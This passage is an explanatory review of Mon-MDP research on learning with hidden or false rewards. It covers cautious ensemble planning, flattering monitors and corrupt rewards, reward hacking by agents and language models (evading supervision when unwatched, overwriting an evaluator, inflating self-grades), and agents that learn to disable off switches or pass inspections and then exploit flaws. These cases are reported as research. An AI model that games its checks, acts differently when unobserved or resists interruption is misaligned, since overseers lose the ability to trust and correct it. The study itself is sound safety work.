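| Rule | Score for watering the unfamiliar plant | Score for watering the familiar plant |
|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 0.33, so water it | 1.00, so water it |
| 5-of-10 | −0.12, so leave it | 0.99, so water it |
| 1-of-10 | −0.80, so leave it | 0.98, so water it |

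The rule is an ordinary average that ignores risk when k equals N, and it comes close to planning for the worst case when k is 1 and N is large. If 30% of a large set of networks predict −1 and the rest predict +1, the average prediction is 0.4, but the lower of two random predictions averages −0.02, and the lowest of ten averages −0.94.

As N grows with k/N fixed, the rule approaches the finance measure *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst k/N of cases. Chen and Bowling chose this family of rules partly because good policies are practical to compute. Maximising a single percentile, such as the return that a policy exceeds in 90% of cases, is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. For k-of-N they use counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for solving games with hidden information. The agent repeatedly improves its policy against an opponent who picks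 the k worst models.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapted this to Mon-MDPs, but their pseudocode ranks the reward predictions for each state instead of ranking whole returns, which can make the method more cautious. Suppose one network predicts +1 for plant A and −1 for plant B, and another predicts the reverse. Watering both plants earns 0 in total under either network, so 1-of-2 applied to whole returns gives 0. Ranking the predictions separately gives −1 for each plant, or −2 in total.

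### Caution has to be learned too

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, had already tried combining many networks with k-of-N in ordinary MDPs. In one test, the agent saw a handwritten digit and chose among eleven actions. Ten named a digit and earned 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which the researchers interpret as asking for help, always earned 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent had to respond to pictures of clothing.

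An agent with a single reward network asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. A 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 29% when it planned for all the pictures together, and on 89% when it planned for each picture separately. Nobody had told it that the eleventh action, asking for help, was safe, but its networks all agreed on that action's reward and disagreed about the others.

This kind of caution requires enough training data. With noise added to the rewards and the networks trained on only 1% of the digits, lowering k no longer made the agent ask for help more often. The networks hadn't yet learned that the eleventh action gave a small but steady reward.

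### The botanical garden

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested k-of-N on the plant-watering robot in a third room. The monitored half had four ordinary plants and four cacti, so this time the robot could observe the penalty for watering a cactus. The unmonitored half had four of each, plus four novel plants whose codes never appeared in the monitored half. The researchers trained 500 reward networks on the monitored data, which took about 83 GPU hours. They then compared a policy based on a single reward network with three k-of-N policies, using 30 random seeds.

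The table shows the average number of times each policy watered each kind of plant per episode. The second column shows the predictions of the smallest weights that fit the data in the weighted-sum example, now with the cactus penalty included (w₁ ≈ 1.07, w₂ ≈ 0.13 and w₃ ≈ −0.93).

| Plant | Weighted-sum prediction | Single network | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 1 | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
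| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 1 | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Novel [1, 0, 0] | 0.87 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Novel [1, 1, 1] | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Novel [0, 1, 0] | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Novel [1, 0, 1] | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Novel [0, 0, 1] | −1.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The single-network policy watered the [1, 0, 0] plant about as often as the ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that [1, 0, 0] looks like a "super-plant" because it is the exact opposite of the cactus code, [0, 1, 1]. The weighted sum leads to a similar explanation. Ordinary plants and cacti share the middle number, so the network has to tell them apart by the other two. It learns to associate the first number with a reward for watering and the third with a penalty. The [1, 0, 0] plant has only the first, so its predicted reward is high.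 Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the sum also predicts that the robot will rarely or never water the other four novel plants.

The 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 policies watered the [1, 0, 0] plant about a fifth as often as the single-network policy. Most of that reduction came from averaging many networks. The 10-of-10 policy, which ignores risk, cut the figure from 4.01 to 1.23. Concentrating on the worst predictions lowered it by a further 33% with 5-of-10 and 39% with 1-of-10. For the [1, 1, 1] plant, averaging made no difference and concentrating on the worst predictions cut watering by about half, though that plant got little water to begin with.

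The figure of a fifth is also uncertain because the single-network policy's results varied widely between runs. Their average was 4.01, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 8.02. If the true average were near 0.81, the 1-of-10 policy's 0.75 would be only slightly lower. The comparison with the 10-of-10 policy is more reliable because that policy's interval is much narrower, from 1.10 to 1.37.

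The totals may make the 1-of-10 policy look much more cautious about novel plants with the code [1, 0, 0] than it was, because there are fewer of them than ordinary plants. If each novel plant is equally likely to have any of the five codes, an episode contains 0.8 plants with this code on average, compared with four ordinary plants in each half. The policy would then have watered each plant with this code about 0.9 times and each ordinary plant on the unmonitored side about 1.2 times.

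The experiment measures how cautious the policies are, but it doesn't specify a true reward for watering the novel plants, so it's also unclear whether watering them less is better. If they were ordinary plants with unusual leaves, the cautious policies would be neglecting them.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

A k-of-N policy is cautious only where the networks' predictions differ, and all the networks may make the same mistake. In the plant-cactus room, training pushes all 500 networks towards small weights, so they could all settle near 0.6, 0.6 and 0. Each would then predict a reward of about +0.4 for watering a cactus, and even a 1-of-10 policy would water it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that robust planning produces caution only if the agent's uncertainty has the right form.

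The published experiments don't test this case. The reward-model robot that watered cacti had a single reward network, while the robots with 500 networks could observe the cactus penalty in the monitored half. Running the k-of-N policies in the plant-cactus room would show whether the networks disagree enough to protect the cacti.

A different way of detecting unfamiliar cases has worked on a larger problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a learned reward model to pick the best. With more answers to choose from, the reward model more often picked unusual ones that it scored too highly. To correct this, the researchers trained another network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lowered each answer's score in proportion to this network's error, which tends to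 be larger for unusual answers.

| Accuracy with 512 answers | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, although the researchers had trained the extra network only on GSM8K. On the other two, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked better still. A poor reward model can therefore make results worse even when the agent discounts the model's predictions for unfamiliar cases.

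For Mon-MDPs, the evidence so far comes from one family of small simulated rooms, where three numbers describe each type of plant and only half of the room is monitored. Performance declined in both the monitored and unmonitored halves when training continued beyond 5 to 7 million steps, so a reward model that works at first may not keep working.

All of these rooms also have truthful monitors. If a faulty sensor rewarded overwatering, all 500 networks would learn the same false reward, so even a k-of-N policy would overwater.

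## What happens when the monitor reports false rewards?

False reports can mislead even an agent that handles missing rewards correctly. The convergence proof and the bound on learning time don't cover this case, because both assume a truthful monitor.

Parisi and colleagues show the problem with clipping, in their example with the states A, B and C. Suppose the agent asks for monitoring on every move, and the monitor cuts each reward to the range from −1 to 1:

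| Loop | True reward per round trip | Reported reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −10 + 2 = −8 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| B and C | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

The agent gets a number on every move, but the numbers are the same on both loops, so it can't learn which loop is better from any amount of data. An agent that reads ⊥ as zero also goes wrong in this example, but it would choose correctly if it saw every reward.

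Clipping never reverses the order of two rewards, so it never makes −10 look better than −1. But the agent adds up rewards, so their sizes matter too. A monitor that divided every reward by 10 would report −0.8 for the first loop and 0 for the second, and the agent would correctly choose the second. Dividing by 10 can still do harm if there is a monitor reward, because a request penalty of 0.2 would then count as much as an environment reward of 2.

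### Does reward shaping fit the model?

Some false rewards are useful. In *reward shaping*, a designer adds bonuses to the rewards to guide a learner towards its goal. The standard method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In a task that never ends, the discounted bonuses cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

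Parisi and colleagues cite shaping as a reason to think that truthfulness may not be necessary for learning. In an appendix, they also describe shaping as a special case of an invariant Mon-MDP whose monitor has only one state and one action. This second claim is wrong as stated, because the shaping bonus depends on where the agent was and where it went. The monitor function M takes r^e, s^m and a^m as inputs, and with one monitor state and one monitor action, only r^e can vary.

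For example, suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal, γ = 0.99, and the agent is two steps away. The bonus for moving closer is 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01, and the bonus for moving away is 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97. If r^e is 0 for both moves, M receives the same input for both, so it can't give them different bonuses.

A monitor with more states could record the agent's recent positions, because P^m takes the environment's state and action as inputs. But M's inputs still wouldn't include the current move, so the bonus would come a step or two late. The simplest fix is to let M take the environment's state, action and next state as inputs.

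The first claim is still reasonable, because a monitor can report false rewards on every step without changing which policy looks best. For example, a monitor with only one state could double every reward.

### A monitor that flatters

Suppose that on each step a robot either empties its bucket on the floor, for a true reward of −10, or stands still, for a true reward of 0. The monitor always reports 0 for standing still. For emptying the bucket, it reports −10 in its HONEST state and +1 in its FLATTERING state. The robot can switch the monitor's state with a monitor action. The monitor reward is always 0, the task never ends, and γ = 0.99.

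An ordinary Q-learner that treats the proxy reward as the real one has separate table entries for the two monitor states. In FLATTERING, emptying the bucket forever appears to be worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If the monitor starts in HONEST, the robot can stand still for one step while it switches the monitor and then collect the +1s, which gives an apparent return of 99. It therefore learns to switch the monitor to FLATTERING, although its true return is −990. It would do so even if switching incurred a one-off monitor penalty of just under 99.

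**An agent with one estimate per environment state and action.** A reward-model agent averages all its reports for emptying the bucket, whichever state the monitor was in. If a share h of those reports is honest, the average is

−10h + 1 × (1 − h) = 1 − 11h

| Share of honest reports | Average report for emptying the bucket | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | −4.5 | Stands still |
| 1 in 5 | −1.2 | Stands still |
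| 1 in 10 | −0.1 | Stands still |
| 1 in 20 | +0.45 | Empties the bucket |

The robot uses the same estimate in both monitor states, so it has no incentive to switch to FLATTERING. But the estimate is biased, and it turns positive once fewer than 1 in 11 reports are honest. Even when 1 in 5 reports is honest, the robot would empty its bucket for any visible gain above 1.2, although the true loss is 10.

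The errors also accumulate. After ten honest reports, it takes 101 flattering ones to make the average positive. The robot then empties its bucket on every step, and if the monitor stays in FLATTERING, each report raises the average further. After 1,000 flattering reports, it would take 91 more honest ones to stop the robot, and each would follow another spill.

The agent's true objective contains r^e and r^m but not the proxy reward, so emptying the bucket gives a reward of −10 in either monitor state. The best policy is to stand still, which gives a return of 0, and switching the monitor cannot improve on that.

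A robot that kept a separate average for each monitor state could at least detect that some reports are false. In a Mon-MDP, r^e can't depend on s^m, so if the reward for an act is fixed, reports of −10 and +1 for it can't both be true. But the robot can't tell which is false. It would see the same reports in a home where the floor needs a soaking before the robot mops it, so that emptying the bucket really earns +1 and the report of −10 is false.

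### Corrupt rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved results about learning from false rewards seven years before the first paper on Mon-MDPs. It defines a *corrupt reward MDP* as an ordinary MDP with a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The model has no separate monitor, so whether a reported reward is true depends on the environment state.

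Their impossibility result applies when any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. In that case, every policy's worst-case regret, measured in true reward, is at least half the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The mirror image replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and adjusts the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent therefore behaves identically in both. Suppose an agent can earn anything from 0 to 100 over 100 steps. A policy that earns 70 in one environment earns 30 in the mirror image, where the best policy earns 100, so its regret there is 70. No policy can keep its regret below 50 in both.

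Everitt and colleagues next make stronger assumptions, namely that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. They consider one agent that maximises observed reward and another that maximises expected true reward, given a prior over possible corruption. Even under these assumptions, there are sets of environments in which both agents do almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, their worst-case loss approaches 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

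The second agent fails because its observations eventually lead it to prefer one state. The same observations could come from an environment where that state is the worst and the state with the lowest reported reward is the best, even though only those two states have false reports. This matters for Mon-MDPs because Parisi and colleagues suggest that an agent could cope with untruthful monitors by keeping a belief over the reward, and such a belief needs some evidence about which reports to trust.

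### Checking one report against another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward for a state only while it is in that state, so it can't check a corrupt state's report against anything else. Everitt and colleagues study *decoupled* feedback, where the agent can also learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, for example by watching an expert or hearing a story. Suppose at most q states give corrupt reports. They prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either

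- from at least one state that it knows to be safe, or
- from more than 2q different states, in which case it takes a majority vote.

The average regret per step then falls to zero in the long run.

A Mon-MDP can provide this kind of check without stories or experts, since the agent may see the reward for the same act in several monitor states. If the robot knew which state was HONEST, it could ignore reports from the other. If it knew only that at most one monitor state gave false rewards, it would need a third state to compare. Reports of −10, −10 and +1 would then show that the true reward was −10.

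The reward-model agent discards this evidence by averaging the reports from all monitor states together. If only 5% of the reports come from the two honest monitor states, the average is still +0.45. A vote that counts each monitor state once gives −10, however often the robot visits FLATTERING.

The vote relies on the limit q being correct. Everitt and colleagues consider such a limit plausible for faulty sensors but less so for a supervisor's systematic misjudgements. Errors shared by several judges are also a practical problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes.

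When no such check is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent pick at random among states whose observed reward is high enough, instead of seeking the highest one. This works best if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, because the agent then probably picks a good one.

### The absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), another early study, includes a small test in which a penalty sometimes goes unreported. An agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 on every step. The short route crosses a tile with a penalty of 30. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. When the supervisor is absent, the reported reward leaves out the tile's penalty. A hidden score, which the researchers use to judge the agent, always includes it.

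With the route lengths given in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the returns are:

| Route | Reported, supervisor present | Reported, supervisor absent | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over the tile | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| Long, around the tile | 41 | 41 | 41 |

In Mon-MDP terms, the monitor state is whether the supervisor is present. When the supervisor is absent, the monitor reports a false reward rather than no reward, so the agent receives −1 for stepping on the tile when the true reward is −31. This setup resembles the flattering monitor, except that the agent can't choose the monitor's state.

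Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. In a related test, the agents had to water tomatoes but could also put a bucket over their heads, which made every tomato look watered. Both learned to use the bucket, much as the Q-learner above switches the monitor to FLATTERING.

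One remedy that Leike and colleagues discuss is random inspection, so that the agent always has reason to act as if watched. If the agent couldn't tell when the supervisor was present, the short route would appear to be worth 47 − 30p on average, where p is the chance of an inspection. The long route is better once p is above 20%. A reward model that ignores the supervisor's presence gives the same threshold because it averages the penalty over all visits to the tile. If the supervisor is present half the time, the model's estimate for the short route is 32. Although this estimate is wrong, it leads the agent to take the long route, as intended, whether or not the supervisor is present.

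Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the test with language models, which received the grid as text and no description of the rewards. Without any training on the task, the models got these average returns:

| Model | Reported return | True return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | 17.1 |
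| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 13.5 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the difference as exploitation of the reward, but these numbers are weak evidence for that. The models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was present. An agent that always crosses the tile avoids a penalty of 30 in half of the episodes, which produces a difference of 15 without any exploitation. The models may not have known that the tile was harmful.

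Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models on the reported reward. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a reported return of about 40 and a true return of about 25. An agent that always crossed the tile would average at most 32 in reported return, so this model had probably learned to go around the tile when supervised and cross it when not. Following that policy perfectly gives a reported return of 44 and a true return of 29, whereas always going around gives 41 for both. In their tests, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the unsafe behaviour.

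### Language models and faulty checkers

Much recent work on false rewards concerns language models that learn from automatic checkers. The model answers a question, and a program or another model gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. A right answer earns 1 − FN on average, where FN is the rate of wrongful rejection, and a wrong answer earns FP, the rate of wrongful acceptance. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the difference

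J = 1 − FN − FP

In the mathematical model, accuracy rises if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and collapses if J is negative. Experiments in training a model to write Python programs showed the same boundary at J = 0.

The 1-in-11 threshold also comes from the requirement that the better action have the higher average report. With rewards of 0 and 1 and equal error rates, learning fails once half of the reports are false. The robot can tolerate a larger share of false reports because one accurate −10 outweighs nine false +1s.

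Below that point, random errors can do surprisingly little damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a best average test score of 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%. Most settings had only one training run, so small differences mean little. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that noise slows learning without lowering the final accuracy, but noise does lower it when training is limited. Gupta and Joshi list scores of about 15 to 16 from Rad and colleagues' experiments at J = 0.3, compared with 20.8 without noise.

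These thresholds apply when the learner can't influence the errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. In one experiment they describe, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean checker. In another, the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite its own evaluator, and it ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

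*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) provides the closest parallel to the FLATTERING state. It proves that if one action always produces the maximum reported reward and honest work always earns less, an agent that maximises reported reward will choose that action in every state. Africa and Ting also trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and grade their own work. When the grade determined the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95, but the summaries' measured quality was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading.

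In a third condition, the model still graded itself, but the grade didn't affect its reward. Its grades for summaries exceeded the measured quality by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they determined the reward. The incentive explains only part of the inflation, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. Taking the false report out of the objective removes the incentive to inflate it, as it does for the reward-model robot, but doesn't make the reports accurate.

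One remedy is to estimate the error rate and correct for it. If the robot knew h, and knew that every false report was +1, it could recover the true reward from its average report as

(average − (1 − h)) / h

At h = 0.05 the average is 0.45, and the formula gives −10, but it also multiplies any error in the average by 20. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) applies a similar idea to wrongful rejections. A second checker re-examines rejected answers to estimate how often the first is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from such a correction with real checkers. The correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when the true error rates were supplied.

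Occasional access to a trusted checker also helps less than Everitt and colleagues' theorem might suggest. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, using a trusted checker on every tenth training step was enough if the false reward had only stalled learning. Preventing a collapse required one on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. The theorem assumes that the learner accepts what the safe source reports and discards whatever contradicts it, but these models kept learning from the faulty checker on all the other steps.

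## How well does the model describe human supervision?

A supervisor who never reports a false reward can still differ from the monitor in a Mon-MDP. People can stop a robot as well as judge it, may watch it without its knowledge, and change how they supervise over time. A trained system may also pursue the reward it sees instead of the true one.

### A supervisor who can stop the agent

In a Mon-MDP, the monitor can't affect what happens in the environment. A supervisor with an off switch can. Suppose a robot is four steps from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.99 and a monitor reward of zero throughout. On each step, a supervisor who is present stops the robot with probability q, which ends the episode with no reward. The robot can also spend its first step disabling the off switch, although the supervisor may still stop it during that step. Its two options are worth

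walk to the goal: (1 − q)⁴ γ³

disable the switch, then walk: (1 − q) γ⁴

Disabling the switch is better if (1 − q)³ < γ, which here means q above about 0.33%. At q = 10%, walking has a value of 0.64, and disabling the switch first has a value of 0.86. The robot therefore has a reason to escape supervision, even though supervision carries no penalty and the robot knows all its rewards. It would have no such reason in a true Mon-MDP with r^m = 0.

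A modeller can make the example formally correct by moving the supervisor's presence into the environment state, which the transition function P^e may depend on. But the agent still has an incentive to disable the switch, and the model no longer guarantees that an action earns the same reward whether or not the supervisor is there.

The robot's incentive to disable the switch also depends on why the supervisor stops it. Suppose every step carries a 10% risk of an accident that the robot can't foresee, and an accident gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode. If the supervisor intervenes exactly when an accident is about to happen, walking under supervision is still worth 0.64, but disabling the switch first is worth about −2.5. A robot that knew this would leave the switch alone. The incentive to disable it comes from stops that the robot's reward doesn't justify, either because the supervisor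 is mistaken or because the reward leaves out the harm the supervisor is trying to prevent.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning rules that don't teach an agent to avoid interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which leaves the robot with a reward of 0. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, working outside earns at most 0.5 per step on average, so it learns to stay indoors, although its designer considers the outdoor work more important.

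Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy instead of an event in the environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best without further interruptions. Q-learning has this property because its update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, whatever the agent is then forced to do. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns to avoid states where interruptions are common. In one example with γ = 0.5, a route where interruptions can occur is worth 2 without them, and a route where they can't occur is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time, the first route is worth no more than 1.75, so Sarsa settles on the second.

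The guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action, so it can't obey every press of the stop button while it is learning. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, the chance of ignoring a press falls in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps.

The result also depends on what the agent records. If a Q-learner in the four-step example records each stop as a separate action, it values walking at 0.97 and disabling the switch at 0.96, so it walks. If it instead records the move it intended, each stop counts as a result of that move. It then values walking at 0.64 and disabling the switch at 0.86, so it disables the switch.

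Leike and colleagues found the same issue in a grid where the agent had to cross a tile that stopped it half the time, unless it first took a longer route to press a button. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, but the researchers had to change their code so that the agent learned from the action imposed on it instead of the one it had chosen.

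### Agents that learn around their supervisor

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to supervisors who inspect the agent's whole policy before deciding whether to step in. In the main experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. In either task it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in the real task, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

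They compared Q-learning with two versions of Sarsa and with an evolution strategy, which varies the whole policy and keeps the changes that increase total reward. "Virtual" Sarsa updates with the action its policy would choose next, and "empirical" Sarsa with the action that is actually carried out. All 100 runs of each method gave the same result. The averages in the last column follow from the rewards above:

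| Method | Task it chooses | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |
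| Always honest, for comparison | Real | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy found a policy that behaves well in the supervisor's test and exploits the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable, despite earning the least reward, because they exploit the flaw openly and the supervisor finds out.

An agent that is indifferent to interference may fail to avoid it even when it should. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which had left an off switch alone, drank the whisky. The two methods that avoided the whisky also disabled the off switch. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the off switch's interference as an imposed action and the whisky's as an effect of the environment.

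These results suggest that a Mon-MDP learner based on Q-learning could tolerate an intervening supervisor if it recorded imposed actions correctly. The published Mon-MDP experiments don't test this, because their monitors never intervene.

### A supervisor the agent can't see

The agent in a Mon-MDP always observes the monitor's state. A household robot, however, may know that its owner is out but not whether the owner is watching through a camera. Parisi and colleagues suggest the name Mon-POMDP for a model in which both rewards and states may be hidden, but leave its development to others.

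In such a model, the agent would keep an estimate b of the probability that the monitor is ON. Suppose the monitor shows rewards with probability ρ when it is ON and never when it is OFF. Seeing a reward raises b to 1, and seeing ⊥ lowers it to

b (1 − ρ) / (1 − bρ)

With b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, one ⊥ lowers b to 0.17. With ρ = 0.05, it lowers b only to 0.49, so the agent would need many more steps to conclude that nobody is watching. The agent also always sees the monitor reward r^m, so a penalty of 0.2 for each step with the monitor ON would reveal the monitor's state after one step.

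If the monitor reward is the same in every state, a robot that already knows its rewards loses nothing by not knowing whether someone is watching. A robot that is still learning does lose something, because it can't limit its risky experiments to times when it will see the result. Take the earlier example of a risky action that earns either +1 or −1 on every step, with a 40% chance of +1 and γ = 0.9. One trial loses 0.2 on average, and seeing the result is worth 3.6. Suppose a perfectly reliable supervisor is equally likely to be watching all the time or not at all, and monitoring carries no penalty. If the robot knows which, it tries the action only when watched and earns an average of 0.5 × 3.4 = 1.7. If it doesn't know, it tries the action once, gives up if it sees ⊥, and earns an average of −0.2 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.6. The loss is small here, but it would be much larger if a failed trial could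 do serious damage, such as flooding the kitchen.

Hiding the supervisor can also be useful, since an agent that can't tell when it is being watched can't behave differently when it isn't. If this is impossible, Leike and colleagues suggest a penalty based on the *mutual information* between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If the supervisor is present half the time, the mutual information is one bit for an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut only when alone, and zero for an agent that always takes the same route. In a Mon-MDP with a button, however, the penalty would also penalise harmless differences in behaviour, such as walking to the button only when the monitor is ON.

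### A supervisor who changes

A Mon-MDP's monitor follows fixed rules, but it can still describe some human habits because its state can include a person's mood or level of attention. For example, an owner might move from RELAXED to VIGILANT after the robot carries a full bucket across a carpet. The monitor's transition function, P^m, allows this because it takes the environment's state and action as inputs. It doesn't take the reward, so the model can't describe an owner who becomes vigilant only after an unlucky outcome unless the environment state records that outcome.

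The model doesn't describe a person who revises the rules in response to the agent's policy. In the absent-supervisor test of Leike and colleagues, an agent that maximises reported reward and can't tell when it is supervised takes the safe route only if the chance of an inspection is above 20%. If the supervisor inspects 30% of the time, the agent takes the safe route. The supervisor, seeing only good behaviour, may then cut inspections to 10%, and the agent switches to the short route. This is a game between two decision-makers, and neither can work out the best choice by treating the other as a fixed process. An agent that pursued the true reward would stay on the safe route throughout.

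A human supervisor may also know things that the agent doesn't, and the reverse. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a single decision in which an AI assistant can act at once, shut itself down, or wait for a human to approve or stop the action. Both receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. In one example, the action is to run a program that deletes files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is installed, and only the assistant knows which version the program was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program pays 0:

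| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs programs for version 1.0 without asking and waits only with the others, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human because it has information that the human lacks. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human already knows about the situation. Otherwise, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

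A Mon-MDP can't represent a supervisor who adapts over time, because its monitor makes no decisions. The off-switch game can't either, because it lasts for only one round. Another gap in the game is that consulting the human carries no penalty.

People also take time to respond. In a Mon-MDP, each report comes immediately and concerns the step the agent has just taken, so an owner who reviews the day's work in the evening can't report a spill from that morning. Krueger and colleagues make the same two assumptions in their work on costly rewards, and note that these assumptions fail when an agent acts much faster than a person can respond. They contrast their approach with TAMER, an earlier method for learning from a human teacher that allows for delays. TAMER usually treats the teacher's signals as judgements of an action's long-term value, like a Q-value, rather than as rewards for a single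 step.

### What rival models can express

Several older models deal with missing information or human feedback:

| Model | What the agent may not see | What determines what it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Mon-MDP | Rewards | A fixed process with its own states, which the agent can influence |
| Partially observable MDP | States | A fixed process, which the agent can influence |
| Active reinforcement learning | Rewards it hasn't asked for | The agent's own requests |
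| Partial monitoring in bandits | Rewards, in a task with only one state | A fixed rule for each action |
| Bayesian persuasion | An outside fact that affects its rewards | Another decision-maker with goals of its own |
| Learning from human feedback | Usually there is no separate reward to hide | A person who gives rewards or advice |

Active reinforcement learning is the framework closest to the Mon-MDP. In Schulze and Evans's version, the agent chooses an action and also whether to see its reward for a fixed penalty c. This is a Mon-MDP with one monitor state, two monitor actions and r^m = −c for asking. The Simple and Penalty grids are therefore active reinforcement learning problems except in how they treat time. The Button grid isn't one, because the agent has to walk to a switch whose effect lasts beyond the current step. Active reinforcement learning also can't represent a request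 that fails or an expert who is only sometimes available.

**Partial monitoring** has a more developed theory. As Krueger and colleagues explain, researchers have sorted partial monitoring problems with two possible outcomes into four classes, according to how fast the unavoidable loss grows with the number of rounds n:

| Class | Growth of the loss | Value of the growth term at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
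| Trivial | None | 0 |
| Easy | n^(1/2) | 100 |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | 464 |
| Hopeless | n | 10,000 |

Ordinary bandits are classed as easy, and bandits with a penalty for seeing each reward are classed as hard. No comparable classification exists for Mon-MDPs. Their categories of solvable, unsolvable and hopeless describe what the agent can learn but not how much reward it loses while learning.

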